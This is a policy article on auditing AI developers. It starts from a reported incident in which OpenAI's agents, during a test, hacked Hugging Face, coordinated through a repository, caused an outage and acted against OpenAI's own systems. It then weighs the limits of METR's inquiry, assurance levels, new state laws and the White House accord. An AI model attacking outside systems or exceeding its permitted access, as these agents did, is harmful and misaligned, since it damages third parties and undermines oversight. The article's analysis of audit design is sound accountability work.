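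OpenAI's technical report covers more than METR's inquiry did. It describes agents communicating through the repository in May, an outage they caused in early July and activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That claim matters to customers, but METR's inquiry did not cover it. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The two documents came out on the same day, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered them together, so readers could easily assume that METR had confirmed everything in OpenAI's report.

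In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said it was also working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to confirm what the models had done on its own network and at Hugging Face. CrowdStrike's work may have covered some of what METR left out, but it was advising OpenAI rather than publishing an independent assessment.

METR considers the inquiry an excellent precedent, and OpenAI shared unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. Critics think the terms were too restrictive. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of "taking full credit for having an independent investigation" despite the limits it had imposed. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that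 the law should require it after serious incidents.

Existing law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, in which agents attacked a real company during a test. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires reports only of narrowly defined "critical safety incidents" involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

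### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, six months before the breach, Brundage and colleagues proposed standard terms for audits of leading AI developers. They defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could establish | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Matches the best existing practice |
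| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | Conclusions about the company's systems and processes that depend less on trusting it | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose any significant deception | That the company has not materially deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

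Suppose a developer says that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the filter in the version the developer supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read incident records and ask staff whether the filter had ever been turned off. The auditor could rule out that the developer had supplied a special version and hidden the records only at AAL-4. METR's inquiry fell well short of that level, since it relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

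The proposal includes several protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and there would be a waiting period for people moving between the two in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. Auditors could choose their own measures and change the scope when they found something unexpected. Under such a rule, METR could have followed the agents' activity past 13 July.

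Brundage and colleagues also want an organisation that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Such a body could recheck a sample of audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat. For many findings, though, it would have to judge the quality of the work without knowing the right answer.

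They call for urgent research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is a central pool, and another is for insurers to choose and pay the auditor. An insurer that has to cover the damage from a cyberattack would lose money if the auditor wrongly passed the developer's safeguards, so it wants to know whether they work. But it would have little reason to look for harms that never lead to a claim. For example, applicants rejected by biased software will rarely find out about the bias, let alone sue. Government funding would avoid that problem, though the auditor would then depend on a budget that politicians could cut.

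Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and others work for the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. Their experience is useful for designing audits, but their employers could gain work if audits became more common.

### New laws and a voluntary accord

US states have started to regulate auditors. Legislators in Illinois, California and Virginia enacted measures in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on some of them.

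| Measure | What it does | What it settles about auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year | Sets rules on access, keeping records and publishing results |
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups on auditing | Leaves standards and procedures to the working groups |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors | Bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits |
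| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law | Nothing yet, though legislators may consider a bill in early 2027 |

Only the Illinois law requires a developer to have an audit, and it makes the developer responsible for arranging it, which is closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the new one. California's two measures regulate who may audit and how, so they could improve auditors' competence without changing whom the auditors have to please. The state could also use a register to assign auditors at random.

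The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and therefore weaker than a state law. It calls for an external auditor to assess whether a company's safety controls work and report to a board committee, which is to make sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, its measures may eventually become law.

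The signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to some deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

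A company may hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will use to judge its controls. Because the company will set those standards itself, the auditor could truthfully report that the controls met them even if the standards were too low. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which could mean anything from reading a quarterly summary to testing every new model.

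### Who gains from stricter rules

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that audits controls it helped design, which would have a reason to overlook its own mistakes. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work.

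These requirements are sensible, and they would also help Schellman. If developers had to use accredited auditors, firms that already had accreditation would face less competition. Her list would also still let the client choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. Disclosing an auditor's conflict of interest to readers doesn't remove it. Desai does acknowledge that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers.

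CDT, a civil society group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the people their products affect. It cites New York City's bias audit law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A company that has passed a narrow audit can show the certificate to customers or a court, even if an applicant was harmed by something the auditor never examined and has nothing comparable to show.

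Rules meant to keep out incompetent auditors could also keep out independent ones. California's ban on unregistered audits targets a market where anyone can sell a certificate. Whether it also affects journalists and academics who test products without permission depends on how the law defines an AI audit and how hard it is to register. If the definition covered any systematic test of an AI system, a reporter who sent matched CVs to an employer's hiring software would have to register first. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. A university team could probably meet that condition, but a job seeker who compared her results with a friend's might not know about it.
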